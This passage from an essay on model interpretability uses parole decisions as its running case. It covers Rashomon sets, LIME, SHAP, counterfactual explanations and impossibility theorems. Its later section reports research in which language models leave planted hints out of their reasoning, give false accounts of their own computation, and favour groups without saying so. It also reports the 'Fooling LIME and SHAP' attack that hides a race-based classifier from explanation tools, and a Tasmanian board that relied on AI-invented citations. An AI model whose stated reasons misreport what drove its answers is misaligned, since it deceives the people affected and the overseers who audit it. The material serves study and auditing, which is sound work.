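Breiman's 2001 essay also contains the seed of the main theoretical argument against the trade-off. He noticed that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the *Rashomon effect*, after Kurosawa's film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, used it to argue that an accurate simple model will often exist. Write L(f) for the error of a model f on the training data, and L* for the lowest error of any model in the family under consideration. The *Rashomon set* contains every model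 for which

L(f) ≤ L* + θ

where θ is the loss of accuracy we are prepared to accept, perhaps one percentage point. The more models there are in this set, the likelier it is that one of them is simple.

Suppose the family has 100,000 models and 1% of them are good. If the simple models were a random sample of 526 from the family, the chance that none of them was good would be about 0.99^526, or half a percent. If only 0.1% of the family were good, it would take 5,156 simple models to make that chance equally small.

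Simple models are not a random sample, and Semenova and colleagues call the example artificial. They prove a similar result under a more natural condition, roughly that every complex model has a simple one close to it and that small changes to a model change its error only slightly. An analyst can't check directly whether a simple model will do well on future cases, but running several very different algorithms on the same data is an easy way to get a hint. If they reach similar accuracy, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worth the trouble.

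Chance in the outcomes, which statisticians call *noise*, strengthens the argument. Whether a released prisoner is arrested again depends partly on things that no file contains, such as whether he finds a job next spring. Imagine two models, one wrong about 10% of people and the other about 15%. Now suppose that luck reverses each person's outcome with a probability of 20%. A model that was wrong with probability e is now wrong with probability

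0.8e + 0.2(1 − e) = 0.2 + 0.6e

so the two error rates become 26% and 29%. The better model's lead has shrunk from five points to three. If we were willing to give up four points of accuracy for a simpler model, the second one would have been out of the running before and would now qualify.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes another route to the same result. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so a flexible model is more likely to learn chance patterns in its training data. Analysts notice this when they test the model on cases they held back, and they switch to a simpler kind of model. On four real datasets, the best depth for a decision tree fell as the researchers added noise. They also found, across 19 datasets, that good models make up a larger fraction of the models in a simpler family.

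By this argument, a good simple model is likely to exist, but it isn't guaranteed for any particular dataset. Models that are equally accurate overall can also disagree about one applicant, as the three formulas did about the man first arrested at 40, so the board still has to justify using the one that rejects him.

### How large the gap is now

Complex models are clearly more accurate than simple ones on images and free text, where the raw inputs are pixels or words. Rudin points to image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples and are about as accurate as the networks they are based on. These classifiers are still neural networks, though, and are much harder to follow than a rule list.

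Complex models have also become better at predicting from tables. TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, is a *tabular foundation model* that its developers trained once on a huge number of artificial tables. Given a table of past cases and a new case, it predicts the new case's outcome without further training, but the user has no formula to read.

Researchers soon began to build versions that people can inspect. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), Miftachov, Charron and Valentin changed the last stage of a similar model, TabICL, so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. An official could see which earlier prisoners counted towards a score and by how much. On 55 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the inspectable version was right 82.87% of the time on average, against 83.33%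 for the best version of the original. That is about 5 more mistakes per 1,000 people, and the difference was not statistically significant. But a neural network still determines which past cases resemble the new one, so the board might know which prisoners a score is based on without knowing why those prisoners were considered similar. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) pursues the same goal with linear models.

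With older, simpler models, the gap varies much more. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several methods on seven datasets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights each possible outcome equally. The better of logistic regression and a decision tree trailed the best black box by 0.015 on one dataset and by 0.19 on another. XNNTab itself is a neural network made interpretable by splitting its internal signals into separate components. It was never more than 0.064 behind the best black box, and it was slightly ahead on one dataset. An average over many datasets is therefore a poor guide to how much performance a particular agency would lose.

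The agency would also have to try several interpretable methods. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 of them on 216 real datasets. Additive models and automatically discovered equations usually performed best at predicting numbers. For yes-or-no outcomes such as rearrest, the methods had no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics did not predict which method would do best. The study did not include black boxes, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using the best interpretable method.

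The hardest case for Rudin may be a model that reads everything in the file, including letters, psychologists' reports and notes from prison staff. A table leaves most of this out. *Large language models predict cognition and education* found that language models could predict people's education and cognitive ability from essays about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. The people in that study were all born in Great Britain in 1958, and education is probably easier to predict than crime. Still, text can clearly contain information that a short list of features misses. An agency could have a language model extract named facts from the file and put them into a simple formula. The formula would be readable, but the agency would have to check that the model had extracted the facts correctly.

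In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Andrew Bell and colleagues tested an assumption behind most of this debate, that people understand simple models better. Using two real public-policy problems, they gave people tasks such as anticipating a model's output and picking out its most important feature. People sometimes understood black boxes as well as interpretable models, and extra information about a model could confuse them. It would be surprising if people understood a black box as well as a list of three rules, but a regression with forty terms may be hard to understand even though it is classed as interpretable.

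### Accuracy first

The philosopher Alex John London defended the opposite priority in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Like Chesterman, London points to drugs that work for unknown reasons, as aspirin did for decades. Doctors have also harmed patients with treatments that had a convincing explanation but didn't help. London concludes that careful testing protects patients better than an explanation does, and that insisting on interpretable models could lead to deaths if those models are less accurate.

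Rudin would answer that a black box is usually no more accurate than an interpretable model on data in tables, so nobody has to choose between accuracy and interpretability. Where a black box is more accurate, London's argument has considerable force. Being able to read a formula may be little comfort to a prisoner whom it wrongly keeps in prison for another two years.

But the argument relies on good tests, and the asthma case shows how an ordinary test can fail. A model that rated those patients as low risk would have scored well on the hospital's records, because the records included the effects of intensive care. A trial that used the model to decide who received that care could have revealed the danger, and medicine has long run such trials. A parole board cannot tell from its records whether the prediction was right for the people it refused.

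## Explanations computed after the decision

An agency that already uses a black box can still get explanations by running a second program on it after it has produced an output. These are called *post hoc explanations*. The best-known methods change the inputs, record how the output changes, and summarise the pattern, so they work on a neural network, a tree ensemble or a formula that the vendor keeps secret. They cannot show how a model works inside, so the two parole networks that reach the same scores by different internal steps would get the same explanation.

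### A straight line through similar cases

A curve looks almost straight if you zoom in far enough. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea in a method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). To explain one applicant's score, the program

1. invents thousands of variations on him by changing some of his features at random,
2. runs the black box on each variation,
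3. gives each variation a weight, which is smaller the more it differs from him, and
4. fits a weighted sum of a few features to the scores.

The multipliers in that sum are the explanation. LIME is a *feature attribution* method, meaning that it gives each input a share of the output. More formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the black box's score for variation z and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the variation and the applicant, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.

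The two-factor network is small enough to do this by hand. Its risk was 0.7 with both a revocation (a) and youth at first arrest (b), and 0.2 otherwise. Suppose we are explaining the 0.7, and the weight halves with each factor that differs. The man himself then has a weight of 1, the two people with one factor have 1/2 each, and the person with neither has 1/4. The best fit is

risk ≈ −0.02 + 0.33a + 0.33b

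so LIME gives each factor 0.33. The fitted sum puts this man's risk at 0.64, not 0.7, and gives a person with neither factor a negative risk, which is impossible. The multipliers also depend on the size of the neighbourhood. If all four people count equally, each factor gets 0.25. If the weights fall away very steeply, each gets nearly 0.5. Nothing in the network determines which neighbourhood is right.

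Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew which features the models used. These models classified book and DVD reviews, using at most ten features for any one review, and LIME found more than 90% of those features on average. They acknowledge that if a model curves sharply even close to the case being explained, there may be no straight line that represents it faithfully, and they suggest telling users how well the line fits.

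### Sharing out the score

Game theorists use Shapley values to divide a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapts them to models in a method called SHAP. The players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score.

Start with a reference person and change the features one at a time to the applicant's values, noting how far the score moves at each step. The size of each step can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The share of feature i is

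φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference person's. The factorial fraction is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

For the man with both factors, the result depends on the comparison:

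| Reference person has | Share for the revocation | Share for youth at first arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only the revocation | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only youth at first arrest | 0.5 | 0 |

In the top row, whichever factor comes second adds the whole 0.5. Each factor comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 0.25. In the middle row, the reference person has also had a revocation, so changing that feature to the applicant's value has no effect, and youth at first arrest gets the whole 0.5.

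All three rows are correct. The top row explains why this man scores higher than someone with neither factor, and the middle row explains why he scores higher than other people with a revocation. SHAP programs usually average over many reference people, often taken from the training data, so the shares they report depend on who is in that group.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the score among the features has three desirable properties. The shares add up to the difference in scores, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. That rules out LIME's shares of 0.33 and 0.33, which do not add up to 0.5. But the proof applies only after someone has chosen the comparison.

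Even the invented logistic tool, whose formula anyone can read, has this problem. In a weighted sum, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose people in the reference group have three convictions on average, one in five has had a revocation, and their average age is 35. The 45-year-old with five convictions and a revocation then has Shapley values of 0.6 for his convictions, 0.64 for the revocation and −0.4 for his age. The contributions in the formula itself were 1.5, 0.8 and −0.6. A letter giving the "main reason" for his score would name the convictions if it used the formula's contributions and the revocation if it used the Shapley values.

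With many features there are too many subsets to try, so the general-purpose program KernelSHAP estimates the shares from a sample. It fits a weighted sum as LIME does, using weights that Lundberg and Lee derived to give Shapley values. For tree ensembles, TreeSHAP uses the trees' structure, as *XALIGN* (2026) notes, and can calculate the shares without sampling error for a given reference group, though somebody still has to choose that group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that TreeSHAP also takes less computing than LIME, and found SHAP more stable than LIME in its own tests.

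### What would have changed the decision

A *counterfactual explanation* states which different inputs would have changed the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. Most people can understand this explanation, and the lender can give it without revealing its formula.

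The usual aim is the smallest change that works. If x is the applicant's real data and y′ is the score he needs, the computer looks for altered data x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where d measures the distance between the real and the altered data. The program raises λ until the altered applicant's score is close enough to y′. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the features, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few things.

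Several changes would each bring the 45-year-old with a 67% score under the 50% cut-off. Without the revocation, his log-odds fall from 0.7 to −0.1 and his probability to 47.5%. With two convictions instead of five, his log-odds are −0.2 and his probability is 45%. The board could truthfully tell him that the revocation made the difference, or that the convictions did.

The distance formula doesn't determine which of these to tell him, because it measures typical variation by the median absolute deviation, which is zero for a yes-or-no feature unless the population is split evenly. Someone therefore has to decide how many convictions should count as much as one revocation.

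A counterfactual can still be very useful to him. If his file wrongly says that a board revoked his parole, he learns that the mistake is why he lost his chance. Wachter and colleagues count helping people find such errors among the main uses of counterfactuals.

They also show how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They asked what would have to change for each of five students to get an average predicted score. Some answers found with a crude measure involved impossible grade averages, such as −1.6 and 8.4. With the better measure, the answers for three students changed only their exam score. The answers for the other two, who were Black, changed both their exam score and their race, to white.

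Two of the five explanations therefore showed that the network used race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that does not change race is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

An organisation could exploit this. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender, Bob, who tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she needed more income and two more years of work. Changing only her gender to male would also have made the model accept her. Bob had said he preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so by his own rule he should have told her that.

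Bob could also choose his rule after looking at the options. In another of their examples, one explanation avoids gender. It ranks third if the rule is to change the fewest features and first if the rule is to minimise distance, and both rules are reasonable. Hinns and colleagues found that auditors could rarely detect this kind of selection, even with full access to the procedure, because honest explanations already varied so much. They recommend standard procedures that others can reproduce. For instance, a parole board could publish its rule before it scores anyone.

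### When the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports that 21 of the 25 data scientists interviewed had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One interviewee described a loan refusal where one method counted a bankruptcy as a reason for refusing and another counted it as a reason against it.

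Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement by applying six feature attribution methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, to models trained on four datasets. One dataset covered 4,937 defendants with COMPAS scores and had seven features. One of their measures was the correlation between two methods' rankings of the features, which is 1 when the order is the same and −1 when it is reversed. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for some defendants.

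The explanation methods generally disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features, and they disagreed at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regressions. On images, however, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the regions of a picture very similarly, with a correlation of about 0.9.

The researchers also showed people who work with these methods pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

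*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) replies that much of this disagreement is to be expected, because the methods calculate different quantities, and that disagreement counts as evidence against a method only when the comparison, the output and the way of varying the inputs are the same. For the two-factor network, the pairs 0.33 and 0.33, 0.25 and 0.25, and 0 and 0.5 are each the right answer to a slightly different question.

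This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it does little to help the prisoner. A chart of feature shares seldom comes with a description of the question it answers, and he may not know that other questions were possible.

*XALIGN* treats agreement between methods as a sign that an explanation is robust, and disagreement as a reason for an analyst to look more closely. This seems sensible for an analyst, although methods that probe a model in similar ways can make the same errors.

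### Tests against a known answer

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually did. Researchers can test explanation methods for it by trying them on a model that people can already read. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) did this with an interpretable model of heart disease risk, using Kendall's τ to compare each method's ranking of the features with the model's true ranking. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.87 means that about 94% of pairs of features are in the right order.

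KernelSHAP reached 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME levelled off at about 0.63, or 81% of pairs, however many samples it used. Its list of the ten most important features left out about four of the true ten. These rankings cover the model as a whole, so they don't show how often the methods would mislead an individual patient. Still, LIME did much worse here than its inventors' tests on reviews suggest.

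Nobody knows the true ranking for a real black box, so researchers use indirect measures. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) describes one, scored from −1 to 1, that tests whether altering the features with large shares changes the prediction most. Such a measure needs care when features interact. In the two-factor network, removing either factor lowers the risk by 0.5, twice its share in the top row of the SHAP table.

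These tests all rely on the developer being honest. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) examined what a dishonest one could do. Using ProPublica's COMPAS data, they built a classifier that rated defendants high risk if they were African American and low risk otherwise. They disguised it by exploiting how LIME and SHAP run a model on invented people, who often look unlike anyone in the real data.

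The disguise fooled LIME, which ranked an irrelevant made-up feature above race for every defendant in the test. SHAP was harder to fool, but in the simplest version of the attack it still did not rank race first for 84% of defendants. A regulator who relied on these explanations could have approved a tool that decided by race alone.

The experiment shows that this is possible, but it isn't evidence that any agency has done it. A table of the classifier's real decisions by race would have exposed it at once. Wachter and colleagues likewise expect large statistical analyses to be better at finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

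### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Better software might improve the scores in such tests, but some limits are mathematical. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved one such limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), for methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference group's average score. It is linear if, for a model that just adds up separate effects, each feature's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties.

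Suppose a black box uses only age and gives a risk of 0.7 to both the 45-year-old applicant and a 30-year-old reference person. The difference in risk is zero, so age must get a share of zero. Its share is zero whether the risk is falling at 45, so that waiting a year would help the applicant, or rising, so that waiting would hurt him.

The theorem generalises this. Suppose an auditor uses the shares to judge how a model responds to small changes in a feature, for example whether the risk rises or falls with age. The auditor's *sensitivity* is the guaranteed chance of detecting a rise when there is one, and the *specificity* is the guaranteed chance of not reporting one when there is none. Then

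specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than guessing. An auditor who is sure of detecting 80% of rises can't be sure of avoiding false alarms more than 20% of the time.

The proof assumes that the feature can take a range of values and that some of the reference group fall outside the small range the auditor is asking about. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with different behaviour further away. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this second condition, but plain weighted sums do not, and the usual methods give the right answer for them.

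The theorem is also about guarantees over all models in the family, so SHAP could still do well on the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten neural networks on each. They found the true answers by changing a feature and running the model again. SHAP's performance was close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that look only at inputs similar to the applicant's sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but they also failed in many cases.

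They propose skipping the attribution and instead running the model many times on altered inputs. In one example, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect with over 90% probability whether a model was sensitive to any of ten features, as long as its output could not change too abruptly. A computer could run a parole-scoring model that many times quickly.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit, which applies even to extremely simple functions if some features are correlated. It proposes giving shares to groups of features instead of single ones. In the two-factor network, the combination of revocation and youth at first arrest would get the whole 0.5, which is much closer to simply saying that he has both.

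In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation *uninformative* if it doesn't let someone who already knows his score rule out anything about how the model treats other people.

SHAP is provably uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Such a tree can give any scores to a finite sample of other people without changing the SHAP values for the person receiving the explanation. SHAP becomes informative if that person knows a limit on the tree's depth. A counterfactual is uninformative for functions that can bend anywhere, unless the person knows that it is the nearest one or that the score cannot change too fast.

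Real models have limits, and an agency could publish them. But an explanation counts as "informative" if it rules out anything at all. A limit of 50 questions per tree would therefore satisfy the theorem, though a prisoner would learn almost nothing from it. Günther and colleagues suspect that only models that are already simple have useful explanations of this kind for everyone.

### Finding faults in data and models

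These limits matter less to a developer looking for faults, who can test a misleading hint and discard it, than to a prisoner, who usually has only one explanation and no way to test it.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell messages in an online Christianity group from messages in an atheism group, and it was right 94% of the time on test messages. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. On web pages about the same subjects, the model was right only 57% of the time. The researchers then asked people with no training in machine learning to use LIME's explanations to mark words that the model should ignore. Removing those words made the model considerably more accurate on the web pages.

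In another test, the researchers deliberately trained a bad model to distinguish huskies from wolves, using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Twelve mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing explanations of the predictions, and 25 did afterwards.

Counterfactuals can reveal faults too. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) searched for the smallest change that would turn a credit model's rejection into an acceptance. For one applicant, that change was requesting a very slightly larger loan. A lender would want to know about this behavior, and the applicant would have good reason to complain.

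In each case, the explanation pointed to something people could recognise as absurd. A fault that looks plausible, such as too much weight on age at first arrest, is harder to spot.

### An explanation that always matches

Rudin objected that an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. Even LIME's inventors had earlier made a similar point, writing that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model.

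The objection works well against LIME, whose line gives 0.64 where the network gives 0.7, but less well against counterfactuals. "Without the revocation, your score would have been 47.5%" is exactly true, and anyone who can run the model can check it. It could not replace the model, because it covers only one change to one man's data. Shapley values for a stated reference group can be exact in the same way. An explanation can therefore be completely accurate without being the model if its scope is very narrow.

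But a true statement about one alternative leaves the man to guess about the others. With the formula, he could work out the effects of the revocation, the convictions and his age without an official choosing which of them to tell him about. An agency that has to use a black box could give him part of this ability by letting his lawyer change the inputs and rerun the model.

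## Reasons written by language models

A language model can read a prisoner's file, recommend release or refusal, and give its reasons in fluent paragraphs. These look much more like a parole board's written reasons than a chart of feature shares does, but they may not describe how the model reached its recommendation. Whether they do depends partly on when the model wrote them.

### What the text could be faithful to

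A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. If the model writes out its reasoning before its answer, that reasoning, which researchers call a *chain of thought*, becomes part of the input to the answer. Developers train *reasoning models* to write a long chain of thought, often called the model's thinking, before replying to the user. The chain of thought can be faithful because it can be one of the causes of the answer. A model that has written "five convictions and a revocation, so high risk" may go on to write "refuse" for that reason. But the whole case file is also part of the input, and the answer may depend on a detail that isn't in the reasoning.

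If an official asks for reasons after the recommendation, they cannot have caused it. A plausible justification will satisfy the request whether or not it matches the earlier computation. Within the same conversation the model can still draw on some intermediate results of that computation, so a true report is possible. But Lindsey and colleagues caught Claude 3.5 Haiku giving a false one. The model added 36 and 59 correctly, and when they asked how, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Their attribution graph showed one pathway estimating the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. The model had described the method taught in schools, which its training text presumably explains many times. (People are unreliable about their own reasons too.)

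An agency could also use a language model only to put another model's feature attributions into words. For the 45-year-old applicant, SHAP assigned 0.6 to his convictions, 0.64 to his revocation and −0.4 to his age. The language model's text only has to match those three numbers, and a clerk can check that it does. An accurate version would be "Compared with the average person in the reference group, your revocation raised your score most, closely followed by your convictions, and your age lowered it." If the language model adds that people with a revocation tend to cope badly with supervision, it has invented a reason. Any errors in the attributions will also carry over into the text, even when it describes them accurately.

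### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test the faithfulness of a model's reasoning by planting a cue. They take a question that the model answers correctly, add a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and ask again. If the model switches to the hinted answer, and does so more often than chance would explain, the hint made the difference. The researchers then check whether the reasoning mentions it:

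disclosure rate = (cases where the reasoning mentions the hint) / (cases where the hint changed the answer)

In a parole file, the hint might be a note that the caseworker expects a refusal. Suppose the model recommends release when the file lacks the note and refusal when the file includes it, and gives only the man's convictions as its reasons. What it wrote about the convictions may all be true, but it didn't mention that the note changed its recommendation.

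*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) made this kind of test well known. One cue was a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. Such cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 tasks. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported an answer the cue favoured, and only one mentioned the cue. They also gave the models short scenes with two people from different social groups and one fact about each. When they swapped the facts, the models often kept the stereotyped answer and cited whichever fact now supported it.

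Those models are long out of date, and they were not reasoning models. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on two reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's reasoning was on average longer when it left the hint out, so looking thorough is no sign that an explanation is complete. Training a model to answer correctly made it disclose hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

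Newer results suggest that it matters a good deal which text an official gets to read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had swayed an open-weight reasoning model, one that anyone can download and run. It looked for the hint in both the thinking and the final answer:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
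| Thinking leaves it out | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

Someone who read only the answers would have learned of the hint in about a third of these cases, compared with 88% for someone who also read the thinking. A refusal letter would normally contain only the answer, so an agency that used such a model would need to keep the thinking and give it to anyone who challenged the decision. Some companies show customers only a summary of the thinking, which would make this difficult.

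The 88% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 25% and 39%, because the models and the hints were different. It is also generous, because the count relied on keywords. A model might mention the caseworker's opinion, say it will ignore it and then follow it anyway, and a keyword search would count that as disclosure. *Lie to Me* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It uses three other language models to judge whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning presents it as a reason for the answer. A hint that the model mentions only to dismiss or check does not count. This is closer to what a prisoner needs to know, but the judges are given at most 4,000 characters of the thinking, perhaps 700 words, so they could miss an admission in a longer text.

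Developers may be able to train models to disclose more. *CRoS* (October 2026) describes a training method that rewards a model when its written reasoning has a causal effect on its answer. In one example, seven differently trained models all abandoned the correct answer to a number puzzle, 1, for the hinted answer, 0. Most of them made up a justification for 0 without mentioning the hint. The model trained with CRoS also answered 0 but mentioned the hint, as did a model trained with an older causal reward, although the latter failed to mention it in another example. These examples were selected as illustrations, so they don't show how often the method works.

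Most of these tests use exam-style questions. Hiring is a closer parallel to parole, and Adam Karvonen and a colleague studied it in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They gave language models job applications with realistic details about the employer, and varied the signs of the applicant's race and sex. The models favoured Black and female applicants, with interview rates differing by up to 12% between groups. The researchers found this difference by comparing decisions across many applicants, as the models' chains of thought gave no sign of it.

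Hint tests may make chains of thought look less informative than they are. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, but it has to write out the intermediate steps of a long calculation, where a reader can see them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found support for this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Models almost always revealed a hint when it was too complicated to use without written reasoning. This finding helps someone watching for an elaborate plot by an AI system more than it helps a prisoner, because the influences he has most reason to fear, such as his race or a caseworker's remark, are simple enough to act on without written steps.

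### Susan Neill-Fraser's parole conditions

In 2026 a court in the Australian state of Tasmania dealt with parole conditions that rested partly on a document whose cited legal authorities did not exist.

A jury convicted Susan Neill-Fraser in 2010 of murdering her partner, Bob Chappell, who had disappeared from their yacht off Hobart on Australia Day 2009. She has always said she is innocent, and all her appeals have failed. The Parole Board of Tasmania released her in October 2022, after 13 years in prison. According to Novaknown's *Court Invalidates Susan Neill-Fraser’s Parole Speech Ban Backed by Nonexistent Cases* (2026), the board's 2022 decision acknowledged that she publicly maintained her innocence and listed no special restriction on talking to the media. There were nonetheless reports in early 2024 that her conditions kept her from addressing a supporters' rally, and it is unclear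 from the published accounts how that restriction arose.

Late in 2024, Susan Neill-Fraser spoke to the director of Griffith University's Innocence Project and asked her parole officer whether she could discuss her case. In December the parole board added a condition that barred her from telling any media outlet, directly or indirectly, that she was innocent or wrongly convicted. The Human Rights Law Centre, a legal organisation in Melbourne, challenged the condition in the Supreme Court of Tasmania in April 2025, and in May the board replaced it with a broader one. According to the centre's statement, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Legal challenge against Tasmanian parole board’s new gag order against Susan Neill-Fraser* (2025), the new condition covered third parties, written statements, social media and podcasts, and also stopped her from disputing her sentence. A breach could have sent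 her back to prison. The board said it wanted to spare Chappell's family further distress.

Shepparton News reported that her lawyers asked in October 2025 for the documents that had been before the board. One was a "rationale document" by the board's secretary, Ben Hancock, which cited cases to support the conditions. In August 2026 the lawyers told the court that those cases did not exist, and on 25 August the board withdrew the condition.

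The court heard the matter on 15 September. Her lawyer, Patrick Coleridge, said that Hancock had used AI to prepare the document and that it had "argued forcefully" for the condition, The Point reported. The court was told that the document's references to similar conditions elsewhere were "AI hallucinations", according to The Queenslander's *Murderer’s ‘gag order’ lifted after AI error discovered* (2026). The State of Tasmania accepted that the board had relied on a document whose authorities were probably AI-generated and did not exist, according to SmarterArticles' *Fake Case Law, Real Gag* (2026). It also conceded that the conditions were invalid.

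Justice Stephen Estcourt declared the conditions invalid because the board had denied Neill-Fraser procedural fairness and because they were legally unreasonable and uncertain, so his ruling did not rest on the fictitious cases alone. It left her murder conviction in place. No one has established that the board's members generated the citations themselves or that the document was their only reason for imposing the conditions.

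Tasmania's attorney-general, Guy Barnett, asked the board for an explanation, and the Department of Justice began a review of whether AI had informed other parole decisions. The government also commissioned the firm KordaMentha to examine how the board is run. Carolino (2026), in *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance*, reports that the firm's terms of reference include any inaccurate AI-generated material put before the board. KordaMentha cannot decide whether any individual broke a professional or legal duty.

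### Checking a citation and checking a reason

Neill-Fraser's lawyers could expose the error without access to the AI system or any knowledge of how it worked, because citations refer to public records. They searched for the cases and could not find them. The board's 2022 decision, which the Tasmanian Department of Justice publishes, also cites court judgments that anyone can look up. If the rationale document had misdescribed a real case, the lawyers would have had to read the judgment, not just search for it, to find the mistake.

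Suppose instead that a language model had recommended the condition, and its written explanation was that it gave the family's distress more weight than her freedom to speak. There is no register to check that explanation against. If the agency had kept the exact model and instructions, it could remove the family's statement and run the model again. This would show whether the statement affected the recommendation, but not that the model had weighed it against free speech as described. An attribution graph might contradict the explanation, as it did for the sum of 36 and 59, but producing one takes specialists with access to the model's internals.

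Even the citations went unchallenged until about 20 months after the board imposed the first condition, when the lawyers raised the problem. They could do so only because there was a court case. In *AI injustice* (Banks, 2026), Sarah Schwartz of the Human Rights Law Centre points out that parole decisions are made largely in private, so an error may never come out unless someone has the means to go to court. Felicity Bell, a legal academic at the University of New South Wales, describes "verification drift", in which busy people check AI-generated material less carefully as they get used to its being right. The Tasmanian board considered an average of 23 matters per meeting in 2024–25, up from 20 the year before. That workload leaves little time for looking up cases, though it doesn't explain what happened to Neill-Fraser.

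The board needed its document to justify restricting her speech, and people can assess a justification without knowing how its author arrived at it. They can check whether the cases exist, whether they support the condition and whether a narrower condition would protect the family. An agency that uses a language model for drafting could require a page reference for every fact and a citation for every legal claim, then have a board member check them before adopting the reasons. These checks would not be enough if the model also recommended the outcome, because even with every reference correct, the recommendation could have depended on something in the file that the reasons never mention.

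## Checking a teacher's value-added score

A teacher who doubts her value-added score can check it only by calculating it again. In 2017 a federal judge in Houston concluded that teachers there had no way to do this, although the school district had used the scores to end contracts.

The judge was concerned with verifiability (whether an outsider can check the data and the calculations), not validity (whether the score measures good teaching). A score can have one without the other. If a district rated teachers by their height, anyone could verify the ratings, but they wouldn't show who teaches well. A secret score might measure teaching very well even though nobody outside the company could confirm it.

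### From test scores to a rating

The simpler of the two main EVAAS models predicts each pupil's score from at least three earlier tests and then fits the equation

score = γ₀ + γ₁ × (predicted score) + α + ε

Here α is the teacher's effect, and ε stands for everything else, such as illness on the day of the test. Software fits the constants γ₀ and γ₁ to the data. SAS argues that adjusting for poverty or other background factors is statistically unnecessary because a pupil's earlier scores already reflect lasting influences of this kind. That reasoning doesn't cover new influences, such as a divorce or a private tutor this year.

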